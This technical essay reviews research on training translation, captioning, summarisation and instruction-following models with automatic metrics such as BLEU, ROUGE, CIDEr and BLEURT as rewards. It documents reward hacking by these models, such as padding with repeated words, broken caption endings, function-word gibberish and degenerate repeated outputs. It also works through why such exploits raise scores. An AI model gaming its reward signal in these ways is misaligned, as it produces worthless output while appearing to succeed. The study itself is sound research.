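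In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticized ordinary training for two reasons. The first was exposure bias, their term for training the system to continue only correct text when in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. The second was that training grades one word at a time, while researchers judge the result by a score for whole texts. An earlier remedy for exposure bias fed the system some of its own words during training but kept the reference's next word as the target. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the system has written "I took a walk", it would learn to write "walk" again.

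Training on BLEU directly is awkward because neural networks learn through tiny adjustments to their parameters. A tiny adjustment usually leaves the output unchanged, and therefore its BLEU score too. However, it does change the probability p(y) of each possible output y, and so it changes the expected score:

expected score = Σ p(y) × r(y)

Here r(y) is the reward, such as the BLEU score of y. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇p(y) equals p(y) × ∇log p(y), the gradient of the expected score is

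Σ p(y) × r(y) × ∇log p(y)

This is an average over the outputs that the system itself would produce, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. BLEU enters only as a number, and nobody has to differentiate it. Methods built on this formula are policy gradient methods, and the simplest is called REINFORCE. In practice, researchers subtract a baseline b, usually an average of the rewards, and adjust the parameters in the direction

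(r(y) − b) × ∇log p(y), averaged over the samples

The baseline makes no difference on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1, but it reduces the noise from using few samples. Training makes samples more probable if they score above the baseline and less probable if they score below it.

Suppose the generator can produce only the two translations above, has one adjustable number for each, and draws each once. The baseline is their mean score, 0.728, and the step size is 1.

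| Translation | BLEU | Score minus baseline | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "now" instead of "not" | 0.815 | +0.087 | 30% | 32% |
| Accurate, with two synonyms | 0.641 | −0.087 | 70% | 68% |

Without a baseline, both scores are positive, so any translation the system draws becomes more probable. If it draws only the accurate one, that translation's probability rises from 70% to 77%, though it has the lower score. Over many draws, the higher-scoring translation still ends up more probable.

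The system gets one reward for the whole sentence, so every word in it gets the same credit. In the first translation, "now" gets as much credit as each of the 15 correct words. The system can learn that "now" was the mistake only by comparing this sample with others, such as one that has "not" in its place and is otherwise identical.

### Minimum risk training

The main alternative came from the tuning of statistical systems. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted it to neural ones. For each source sentence, the method draws a set of samples and treats them as if they were the only possible translations. Each sample gets a share of the total:

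Q(y) = p(y)^α / (sum of p^α over the set)

The "risk" is the average loss under these shares, and Shen and colleagues used negative smoothed sentence-level BLEU as the loss. Lowering the risk therefore means raising the average score of the set, and the gradient of that average is

α × Σ Q(y) × (r(y) − r̄) × ∇log p(y)

where r̄ is the average score under the shares Q. This has the same form as the policy gradient, with the set's own average as the baseline. The constant α determines how much the system's probabilities affect the shares. At Shen and colleagues' setting of 0.005, a translation that is 100 times less probable than another has a share only about 2% smaller. The two translations in the table would have almost equal shares, and their scores relative to the baseline would again be about +0.087 and −0.087.

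Shen and colleagues drew up to 100 samples per sentence and always added the reference to the set. This probably makes gaming harder, because the reference is a human translation with a BLEU score of 1, the maximum. A bad text may score higher than the other samples, but not higher than the reference.

Choshen and colleagues proved that minimum risk training does not maximise the expected score, because it rescales the probabilities within each sample. In their example with three possible outputs, the best value of the system's one parameter is 0.25, but training settles at about 0.295. The expected score is then about 0.560 instead of 0.563, so the error makes little difference in this case.

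### The first results

Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to work from a random start, because random strings of words almost never receive a reward. Their solution, MIXER, began with 25 passes of ordinary training. It then applied the BLEU reward to the last three words of each sentence, then the last six, and so on until the reward covered the whole sentence. On German-to-English subtitles of recorded talks, BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73.

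Most of that gain did not require using BLEU as a reward. The older method, which fed the system its own words during training but still scored it one word at a time, reached 20.12 BLEU, about 80% of the improvement. Exposure bias may therefore have been the bigger of the two problems. Ranzato and colleagues reported only BLEU for translation, and their sample outputs were headlines from a separate summarisation experiment.

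Shen and colleagues had larger gains and better evidence. On five Chinese-to-English test sets, minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points over ordinary training of the same system. The gains were 1.4 points for English to French and 1.6 for English to German. Shen and colleagues suggested that Chinese benefited more partly because its data had four references per sentence instead of one.

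Two people then compared 100 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which system had produced which. The first preferred the BLEU-trained system in 54% of cases and the original in 22%, and the second preferred them in 53% and 25%. The sample is small, but margins this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence from these years that training on BLEU can produce translations that people prefer.

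Shen and colleagues also plotted output length and found that, on long source sentences, the neural systems with and without BLEU training both produced much shorter translations than a phrase-based system. This is probably because neither had trained on sentences of more than 50 words, so the reward never applied to sentences that long. Shen and colleagues didn't count repetitions, but in one printed example the system without BLEU training repeated "chinese" and left out two Senate aides, while the BLEU-trained system made neither mistake.

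*Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* gives the clearest figures on length, for translating scientific papers from Japanese to English. The table shows averages over seven versions of the system, whose length ratio averaged 90% after ordinary training and 98% after minimum risk training. RIBES is an automatic score for word order, and the "length bonus" favours longer translations during the search, without any further training.

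| | BLEU | RIBES | Length ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 23.5 | 74.7 | 90% |
| Ordinary training with length bonus | 25.2 | 74.5 | 100% |
| Minimum risk training | 26.1 | 75.7 | 98% |

The length bonus alone achieves almost two-thirds of the BLEU gain. Without the brevity penalty, BLEU is about 26.2 before minimum risk training and 26.6 after it, so the n-gram precisions hardly changed. But the system maintained them while writing about 9% more, which is an improvement if the added words are correct. The higher RIBES score also suggests that the training did more than correct the length. The output remained slightly short, as expected given the bias of smoothed sentence-level BLEU.

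A small, uncontrolled human evaluation compared two combinations of versions with a phrase-based system. The combination of four BLEU-trained versions scored 48.25, and the combination of six ordinary versions with the length bonus scored 47.50. In this one comparison, readers rated the BLEU-trained translations about as highly as translations that reached a similar BLEU score in other ways.

### Google's GLEU

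Google's researchers tried the same idea on a much stronger system, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They considered BLEU unsuitable for single sentences and devised GLEU, which counts all runs of one to four words together. Its precision is the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference, and its recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that the output recovers. GLEU is the smaller of the two, which is the same as

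GLEU = matches / (number of n-grams in the output or the reference, whichever is larger)

The precision half replaces BLEU's clipped precision. Repetition lowers it because extra copies add to the output's n-grams but not to the matches. This requires a cap on the number of matches. Google's description doesn't include one, but the score must stay the same when output and reference are swapped, which implies a cap. The recall half replaces the brevity penalty, since leaving out words reduces the share of the reference's n-grams that the output matches. The table compares the two scores with "the cat is on the mat" as the only reference.

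| Output | BLEU | GLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reference | 1 | 1 |
| The reference written twice | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| "the cat is on" | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| "the" seven times | 0 | 0.09 |

GLEU is about as strict as BLEU on repetition and omission. It needs no smoothing, because an output with no matching four-word sequence still gets credit for its shorter matches. When the output is shorter than the reference, a useless extra word does not lower the score, so the system gains nothing by leaving out a doubtful word.

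GLEU also doesn't account for meaning, though. In the earlier example about the doctor's advice to Maria, leaving out "not" gives the same GLEU score, 0.83, as replacing "pills" with "tablets".

(A different score with the same name, which *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses as a reward for correcting grammar, has a brevity penalty and also takes the source text into account.)

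### Higher BLEU, same human ratings

Google's researchers trained their system in the ordinary way until it stopped improving. They then trained it on GLEU, with a little ordinary training mixed in for stability, and drew 15 samples per sentence to estimate the baseline. They stopped when BLEU on a development set no longer rose. The table shows test-set BLEU for single systems (averaged over eight) and for all eight combined.

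| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to French, single | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English to French, combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English to German, single | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English to German, combined | 26.20 | 26.30 |

People fluent in both languages then rated 500 English-to-French translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The combined system averaged 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it, compared with 4.82 for human translations and 3.87 for a phrase-based system. Google's researchers gave three possible explanations: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match human judgments of quality. They left reinforcement learning out of their tests on production data because these results "cast doubt on whether RL improves the real translation quality".

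Before reinforcement learning, the neural system beat the phrase-based one by 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points gained from reinforcement learning would have raised ratings by roughly 0.14 points, but they fell by 0.02. The rate comes from comparing two very different kinds of system, so it may overstate how much ratings rise per BLEU point within one of them. The ratings don't show that the translations got worse, but they also give no evidence that the BLEU gain helped readers.

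Google published no length ratios, but its results with different search settings give indirect evidence about length. After ordinary training, adjusting the search to favour longer translations that covered the whole source raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 31.4. After reinforcement learning, the same adjustments raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2. The researchers concluded that the system had already learned not to leave out or add material. Reinforcement learning added 1.7 points with the plain search but only 0.8 with the adjusted one. As in the Japanese experiments, a large part of the gain came from fixing a problem that a simple search setting could also fix.

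### Did the BLEU reward cause the gains?

Choshen and colleagues questioned whether the reward mattered. They trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE, using one sample at a time and a reward based on BLEU, and the BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

With a constant reward, the formula raises the probability of whatever the system samples. These changes cancel out when averaged over all possible outputs, but the system takes a limited number of steps, and most of them raise the probability of outputs that were already likely. In the two-translation example, seven draws out of ten would pick the translation with a probability of 70% and raise that probability further. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect, because probability becomes concentrated on the words that were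 already most likely. In their experiment with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the system's word choices, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

They argued that a peakier system could score higher on BLEU without having learned anything from the reward. Several other reward functions also produced scores between 30.73 and 30.84. Training could also plausibly fix only some errors. When the system's first choice of word was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time, and in their simulations words that started so low hardly gained probability.

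Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* with experiments on German-to-English talks. They first trained one system on talks and another on a different collection of text, so that the second had much more to learn. They then rewarded both for translating talks. The table shows BLEU on the test set.

| Training | First trained on talks | First trained on other text |
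| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The constant reward produced no gains in either case. But it made the second system peakier than any other method, more than doubling the average probability of the system's top choice, so peakiness alone cannot explain the gains. The baseline also mattered, probably because it lets training push the system away from bad samples as well as towards good ones. Choshen and colleagues had reported that subtracting a constant baseline stopped their system from learning.

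The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The reward clearly matters when a system has more to learn, but in both studies a system that had already trained on similar text gained about half a point or less. With so little to gain, it is hard to tell a useful reward from a useless one. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, likewise describes gains over strong, recent systems as difficult to achieve with reinforcement learning.

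An experiment by Shen and colleagues supports this. They trained the same system on three scores and measured the results on Chinese-to-English validation data.

| Trained on | BLEU | TER (lower is better) | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

The three trained systems were not equally good, which suggests that the content of the reward matters. Training on TER, which counts edits, improved TER by seven points but lowered the NIST score by more than a quarter. Much shorter output could explain this, since NIST has a severe penalty for output that is too short, but Shen and colleagues gave no lengths for this run.

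The BLEU reward can cause large BLEU gains, but Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured only BLEU and peakiness and did not ask readers to judge the translations. Their second system may well have translated talks better, or it may partly have learned the phrasing common in its references.

### Weak optimisation as evidence about the guards

Gehrmann writes that rewards based on word overlap led to reward hacking, with models producing non-fluent text that scored highly. None of these translation studies reports such reward hacking, but most measured very little that would have revealed it.

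| Study | Length | Repetition | Human judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranzato and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | None |
| Shen and colleagues | Plotted against source length | One printed example | Two people, 100 sentences: better |
| *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* | 90% before, 98% after | Not reported | No controlled comparison |
| *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* | Indirect evidence only | Not reported | 500 sentences: no change |
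| Choshen and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | None |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer | Not reported | Not reported | None |

Even a thorough check would probably have found little gaming, because the optimisation was weak. Every successful run started from a system that already wrote fairly fluent text, and training could reward only what that system was likely to sample. Google combined reinforcement learning with ordinary training, and Shen and colleagues included the reference translation in every set of samples. The gains ranged from nothing to about seven BLEU points, whereas the direct search by Smith and colleagues gained 31 points and made translations worse for readers.

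These runs might therefore have looked much the same without clipping. If a system almost never repeats whole phrases, the cap on counts almost never applies and has almost no effect on training. The lack of repetitive output would then reflect how the system behaved before reinforcement learning, and wouldn't show that clipping prevents repetition.

The strongest objection comes from Yan and colleagues, whose system learned to output the garbled hotel review during minimum risk training. They trained another system, for German to English, on BARTScore, which rates translations by the probabilities that a language model assigns. That system learned to translate many different sentences as "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. This kind of training can therefore make a fluent system produce repetitive nonsense if the metric rewards it, but training on BLEU led to nothing similar.

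This is evidence for BLEU, but not for clipping in particular. The Mallorca text would score low on BLEU even without clipping, because hardly any reference mentions Mallorca. The BLEU run was also a poor test because the system had almost no room to improve its score. Yan and colleagues attributed this to having already used BLEU to select the best version during ordinary training.

The case for the brevity penalty is somewhat better. The Japanese-to-English systems' translations were initially about 10% too short, so the penalty applied, and training brought them close to the reference length. Precision alone would not generally have rewarded longer output. But the penalty corrected only a mild, accidental fault here, and a generator optimized harder for BLEU might pad its output to reach the reference length.

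None of these studies trained the same neural system with and without each guard, which would test the guards directly. Song and colleagues ran this kind of test on a statistical system by tuning it without clipping.

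## Rewards that lack a guard or gained one later

Researchers have also trained text generators on scores whose guards differ from BLEU's. The table compares seven scores, including BLEU.

| Score | Cap on repeats | Length control | Weight on recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | Yes | Penalty for short output; surplus words lower precision | None |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | Only through precision and recall | Usually more than precision |
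| METEOR | Yes | Only through precision and recall | Much more than precision |
| CIDEr | No | None | About the same as precision |
| CIDEr-D | Yes | Penalty for any difference in length | About the same as precision |
| SIMILE | No | Penalty for any difference in length | Not measured separately |
| BLEURT | No | None | Not measured separately |

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps between the words. CIDEr and CIDEr-D score image captions. SIMILE and BLEURT are meant to compare meanings instead of counting shared words.

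This comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment that adds or removes one guard, because the scores also differ in what they count as a match, and the studies used different tasks, models and training methods. The most informative studies are those that trained the same model on several rewards.

### How CIDEr gained two guards

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write about an image. CIDEr gives more weight to rare n-grams. An n-gram's weight is the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose reference captions contain it. Multiplying each n-gram's frequency in a text by its weight gives a vector, g. CIDEr compares the candidate c with each reference s by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

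CIDErₙ = average over references of g(c)·g(s) / (|g(c)| × |g(s)|)

CIDEr's final score averages the cosine over runs of one to four words. The cosine depends on the proportions of the words, not their number, so writing a caption twice leaves its single-word score unchanged. Vedantam and colleagues noticed that repeating high-confidence words in a long sentence could raise CIDEr.

They therefore designed CIDEr-D to resist gaming. It no longer reduces words to their stems, so "fishes" doesn't match "fishing". It also has a length penalty, and because a system could satisfy that penalty by repeating safe words until the length was right, it clips the counts too:

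CIDEr-Dₙ = 10 × average over references of exp(−(l_c − l_s)²/72) × min(g(c), g(s))·g(s) / (|g(c)| × |g(s)|)

Here l_c and l_s are the lengths of the candidate and the reference. The cap is the n-gram's count in the reference under comparison, whereas BLEU uses the highest count in any reference. The table shows how each guard affects the score of a candidate that consists of "the cat is on the mat" written twice, if the only reference is the same sentence written once and all n-grams are equally rare. The scores leave out the factor of 10, so a perfect score is 1.

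| Version | Score |
| --- | --- |
| CIDEr | 0.95 |
| With the length penalty only | 0.58 |
| With clipping only | 0.48 |
| With both | 0.29 |

The same text gets a BLEU score of 0.42. The guards make little difference on ordinary captions, where the rankings by CIDEr and CIDEr-D had a correlation of 0.94.

### Captions trained on each score in turn

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used a policy gradient method with an unusual baseline, the score of the caption the system would currently produce in normal use, when it picks the most probable word at each step. They trained the same model on four scores, using 113,287 images with five captions each. For CIDEr, they used CIDEr-D as the reward.

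| Trained on | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 28.6 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 90.9 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 24.6 | 53.9 | 94.4 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | 25.9 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 24.5 | 55.4 | 97.7 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 106.3 |

Training on CIDEr, BLEU or ROUGE-L raised all three of those scores and METEOR. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered the other three, which suggests the model was exploiting something specific to METEOR. Rennie and colleagues didn't have people rate the captions.

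CIDEr-D's guards were not enough. In early runs, Rennie and colleagues found that fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains, despite the clipping and the length penalty. They then counted the marker that ends a caption as a word, so a caption that breaks off after "a" contains the sequence "a, end", which no proper reference contains. They report that this completely solved the problem. The reward also had to include the first end marker, because otherwise ending a caption earned no reward and the model wrote run-on captions.

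BLEU's guards would not have prevented these broken endings either. Vedantam and colleagues collected several human captions for one photograph, including "a man fishing in a canoe" and "a lone fisherman sits in a canoe with a pole in the water". Against these two references, the broken caption "a man fishing in a canoe with a" gets a perfect BLEU score of 1. Each of its n-grams occurs in one of the references, and clipping doesn't lower the count for "a" because the second reference also uses it three times. The brevity penalty doesn't apply because the broken caption has eight words and the reference nearest in length has six. Counting the end of the caption as a word lowers its score to 0.89, while the complete caption "a man fishing in a canoe" still gets 1.

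CIDEr-D does slightly better here because it compares the caption with each reference separately. If all n-grams are equally rare, the complete caption scores 0.57 and the broken one 0.54, even without the end marker, but that difference is small for such an obvious error.

Bad endings remained a concern after this work. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (2018) counted them in 5,000 captions from a model trained by the self-critical method with CIDEr as the reward. To reduce them, the paper constrained the n-grams the model could use, and it reports that the captions became more accurate and readable.

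### Repetition as padding

Clipping didn't stop repetition on datasets with longer captions. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, found that models trained on CIDEr-D matched the length of the references partly by repeating the same word several times.

The formula shows why this can raise the score. Suppose that the reference has 40 different words, all n-grams are equally rare, and the caption consists of the first 20 words. CIDEr-D's length penalty multiplies the caption's score by about 0.004. If the model repeats the last word 20 more times, the copies earn no credit because of clipping, and they reduce the rest of the formula by almost four-fifths. But the caption is now as long as the reference, so the length penalty disappears and the score rises about 56-fold.

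BLEU has the same weakness in a milder form, because its brevity penalty is less harsh than CIDEr-D's at this length. The same padding raises its score from 0.37 to 0.48. In both cases the cap works as designed but doesn't prevent repetition, since the extra copies raise the score by reducing the length penalty. The problem is much smaller for short captions. In one of Vedantam and colleagues' collections, captions averaged 8.8 words, and at that length being two words short lowers the CIDEr-D score by only about 5%.

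Dos Santos and colleagues proposed a more flexible version, CIDEr-R, for datasets whose caption lengths vary widely. They report that training on it produced descriptive captions and that its scores agreed better with human judgement.

### Captions that are false

A complete caption of the right length can still describe something that isn't in the video. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) found that CIDEr gave high scores to some incorrect captions that a model sampled during training. Its training method uses a second model to estimate whether a caption follows from the reference, and subtracts a fixed amount from the CIDEr reward if the estimate is low.

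Even without this correction, CIDEr worked better than the other ordinary scores as a reward for video captions, including in human evaluation, so an imperfect reward can still improve a system. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) instead combined CIDEr with a score for the objects and relations in a caption, and human raters preferred the resulting captions.

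*CCCaption* (2026) rewards a caption for recall, the share of the image's facts that it covers, and for precision, the share of its own facts that the image supports. Both are computed over facts instead of words, and neither rewards the caption for imitating a reference.

### Stories made of function words

Training on METEOR did far more damage in *No Metrics Are Perfect* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), where a model wrote short stories about sets of five photographs. After ordinary training, the researchers trained the same model further on each of four scores. Each set of photographs had five reference stories.

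| Trained on | BLEU, single words | BLEU, one to four words | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

The METEOR-trained model wrote stories with sentences such as "They were to be a of the. They were to be in the." The ROUGE-trained model repeated "we the was a . and to the ." four times.

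METEOR pairs each output word with at most one reference word, and ROUGE-L counts each shared word only once, so a missing cap on repeats doesn't explain either failure. Training on METEOR raised the single-word BLEU score from 62.3 to 68.1, even though that score uses both clipping and the brevity penalty. The stories are several sentences long, so the caps on words like "the" and "to" are high.

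BLEU also counts longer n-grams. With n-grams of up to four words, BLEU fell by half for the METEOR-trained model and to zero for the ROUGE-trained one. ROUGE-L lacks this protection because its matches can skip any number of words, so a string of function words can match those scattered through a reference if they come in the right order. METEOR does penalise scattered matches, but evidently not enough. It also emphasises recall, so adding a guessed word can raise the expected score even when the word is unlikely to match. In the earlier example, the word needed only an 8% chance of matching.

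The BLEU-trained model produced no such nonsense, but it hardly learned from its reward either, and its BLEU score rose by only 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues argue that exact matches of three or four words are too rare in stories to guide training. One coherent story about a good restaurant meal scored zero on runs of up to three words because its reference described the food in different words.

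They then showed people a human story and a machine's story and asked which one a human had written, using 150 stories from each model and five judges per story. The judges mistook the machine's story for the human one in 22.4% of cases after ordinary training, 23.4% after training on BLEU and 13.8% after training on CIDEr. CIDEr training made the stories less convincing but hardly changed the other scores. The figure was 38.4% for a model whose reward came from a network trained to distinguish human stories from generated ones. Its METEOR and ROUGE-L scores were almost the same as after ordinary training, so these metrics did not reflect the improvement that readers saw.

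### Higher ROUGE, less readable summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) provide the clearest case of a score rising while readers liked the text less, in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They used the self-critical method to train a system to summarise news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. People then rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary. ROUGE-1 in the table counts single words.

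| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The usual fault was a series of short, broken sentences near the end. A summary about the racing driver Jenson Button ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the ordinary system's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

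Adding stray words to a summary can raise its ROUGE-L score. If ROUGE-L weights precision and recall equally and treats the summary as one text, the score is 2m/(c + r), where c and r are the lengths of the summary and the reference, and m is the length of their longest common subsequence (the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed). An extra word raises the expected score if its chance of lengthening that subsequence is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.39, the threshold is about 20%, which a well-placed "in" or "and" could plausibly reach.

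BLEU would have discouraged such stray words in summaries that were already long enough, because stray words usually add longer n-grams that don't match the reference. In summaries that were too short, its brevity penalty could have encouraged them.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2, which counts two-word runs, as the reward. The summaries then almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped in the middle of a sentence. If this reward also balanced precision and recall, the same calculation may explain why. The system's ROUGE-2 score was about 15 out of 100, so an extra run would have needed a 7% or 8% chance of matching to raise the score. A score based on precision alone would have required about twice that chance.

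The study can't show whether ROUGE encouraged repetition, because the system could not write the same three-word sequence twice at test time. Any tendency to repeat phrases of three or more words would not have appeared in the summaries that people read.

The remedy that worked did not change the reward. Paulus and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with ordinary training on human summaries, which teaches the system what fluent text looks like. Ordinary training had a weight of only 0.0016 in the combined formula, although the two parts were on different scales, so their weights are not directly comparable. Readability rose from 4.18 to 7.04, but the system lost most of the ROUGE-L improvement that reinforcement learning alone had achieved over ordinary training.

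### A length penalty for similarity of meaning

BLEU gives no credit for a good synonym, so Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (*Beyond BLEU*, 2019) trained translation systems on a score based on meaning. The score represents each piece of a word by an embedding, a list of 300 numbers, and averages the embeddings over the sentence. Its similarity measure, SIM, is the cosine between the translation's average and the reference's.

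An average doesn't change when a sentence appears twice, so "the cat is on the mat" written twice has a perfect SIM score. In early experiments, nothing stopped the systems from writing long sentences, often with repeated words. Wieting and colleagues first reversed BLEU's penalty so that it applied only to output longer than the reference, but this favoured short sentences. They then penalised any difference in length:

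LP = exp(1 − max(r, c)/min(r, c))

SIMILE = LP^0.25 × SIM

The researchers chose an exponent of 0.25 because it gave slightly better results, but it makes the penalty mild, and the doubled sentence still scores 0.78. SIMILE also ignores word order, so a shuffled copy of the reference scores 1. To keep the translations fluent, they mixed in ordinary training with a weight of 20% to 40%.

"Beyond BLEU" compared BLEU and SIMILE as rewards for the same kind of system, using minimum risk training. Translators rated how well 200 sentences per language conveyed the reference's meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5.

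| Translation into English from | BLEU score: ordinary, BLEU reward, SIMILE reward | Human rating: ordinary, BLEU reward, SIMILE reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Czech | 17.02, 17.38, 17.60 | 0.98, 0.90, 1.02 |
| German | 27.52, 27.92, 28.56 | 0.93, 0.85, 1.00 |
| Russian | 17.92, 17.97, 18.44 | 1.22, 1.21, 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47, 15.10, 15.47 | 0.98, 1.03, 0.78 |

The SIMILE reward produced higher BLEU scores than the BLEU reward in all four languages. Wieting and colleagues suggest that SIMILE is easier to optimise because it gives partial credit and distinguishes more finely between translations. Training on BLEU raised BLEU in every language but improved the human rating only for Turkish.

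SIMILE failed on Turkish, where repetition was a significant problem in the output of the SIMILE-trained system but not in that of the other two systems. This is the best evidence in these studies that a cap on repeats matters, because the data, model and training method were the same. It is only suggestive, though, because the two rewards differ in much more than the cap and the problem did not appear in the other three languages. The researchers suspect that SIMILE works only if the system already translates reasonably well, since Turkish had the lowest starting BLEU score.

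The Turkish result also shows that clipping may have little effect on a total score, since the system with the repetition problem had the highest BLEU score of the three.

The cap also doesn't guarantee that a BLEU-trained system avoids repetition. For the reference "Workers have begun to clean up in Röszke", one such system wrote "Workers are beginning to clean up workers", which got a sentence-level BLEU score of 29.2. The SIMILE-trained system's correct translation, "In Röszke, workers are beginning to clean up", scored only 26.0.

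### One translation for every sentence

BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings, has neither a cap nor a length penalty. Yan and colleagues trained a system on BLEURT and found a garbled hotel review that scores 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the reference "a". As the system's BLEURT score rose by 15%, its BLEU score fell to zero.

Adding BLEU's guards to BLEURT would hardly have helped. The review has 29 words, few of which occur more than once, so capping word counts would remove little. If the reference had 20 words, SIMILE's length penalty would lower the score by only 11%. The review fails under BLEU simply because its words don't match the reference.

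Yan and colleagues traced the problem partly to the English–German training texts, which contained many similar hotel reviews and so made hotel-review sentences easy for the system to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's training data had the same bias. According to Gehrmann, evaluation metrics share problems with the reward models used to train large language models, including reliance on misleading correlations.

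Missing guards explain more of the failures of BARTScore, the metric that rewarded endless repetition of "Mallorca!". A cap on repeats would directly address that output. When Yan and colleagues used only BARTScore's recall half, the probability of the reference given the translation, they found that a system could add certain suffixes to a correct translation without lowering its score. Those suffixes would lower BLEU's precision.

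Two changes prevented the collapse under BLEURT. One gave ordinary training a weight of 40% or 60%. The other combined BLEURT with another metric. When that metric was BERTScore, which compares the individual words of the two texts by their embeddings, the system no longer gave many different sentences the same translation, and scores on two other neural metrics improved. COMET, another neural metric trained on human ratings, also worked, apparently because it didn't share BLEURT's weakness. Yan and colleagues warn that comparing metrics in this way can't reveal a flaw common to all of them.

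## Large language models trained with BLEU as the reward

Developers usually train chatbots with a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Building one takes many human judgements. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether BLEU could replace it. Using BLEU as the only reward, they trained language models to follow general instructions, and these models performed nearly as well as those trained with a reward model. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model's scores.

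BLEU seems a poor reward for training models to reply to requests, because two good replies to the same request may share hardly any phrases. This is why the story-writing models in the previous section learned almost nothing from it.

### Agreement with chatbot users

Before training any models, Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to a question and pick the better one. Other language models wrote reference answers for 889 of these questions. With five references per question, the answer users chose had the higher BLEU score in 74.2% of cases. Two strong reward models matched users' choices in 76.7% and 77.6% of cases, and always picking the longer answer matched them in 65.1%.

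The study also tested parts of BLEU separately on 18,219 comparisons, with one reference each. Neither the n-gram precision nor the brevity penalty agreed well with users on its own. This is evidence for the brevity penalty but not for clipping, because the precision tested was BLEU's usual modified precision, which already includes clipping.

The brevity penalty's contribution may also come partly from users' preference for long answers. If both answers are shorter than the reference, the penalty by itself always favours the longer one. This was probably common, since the references came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose answers in the smaller test were on average 1.6 times as long as the answers being compared.

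### How GRPO uses the score

For training, Chang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose eight answers have a mean BLEU score of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.04. An answer that scores 0.18 has an advantage of +1.5, so training makes it more probable. One that scores 0.08 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less probable. GRPO also limits how much credit a single update gives for changing an answer's probability. Researchers also call this limit clipping, but it is unrelated to BLEU's clipped counts.

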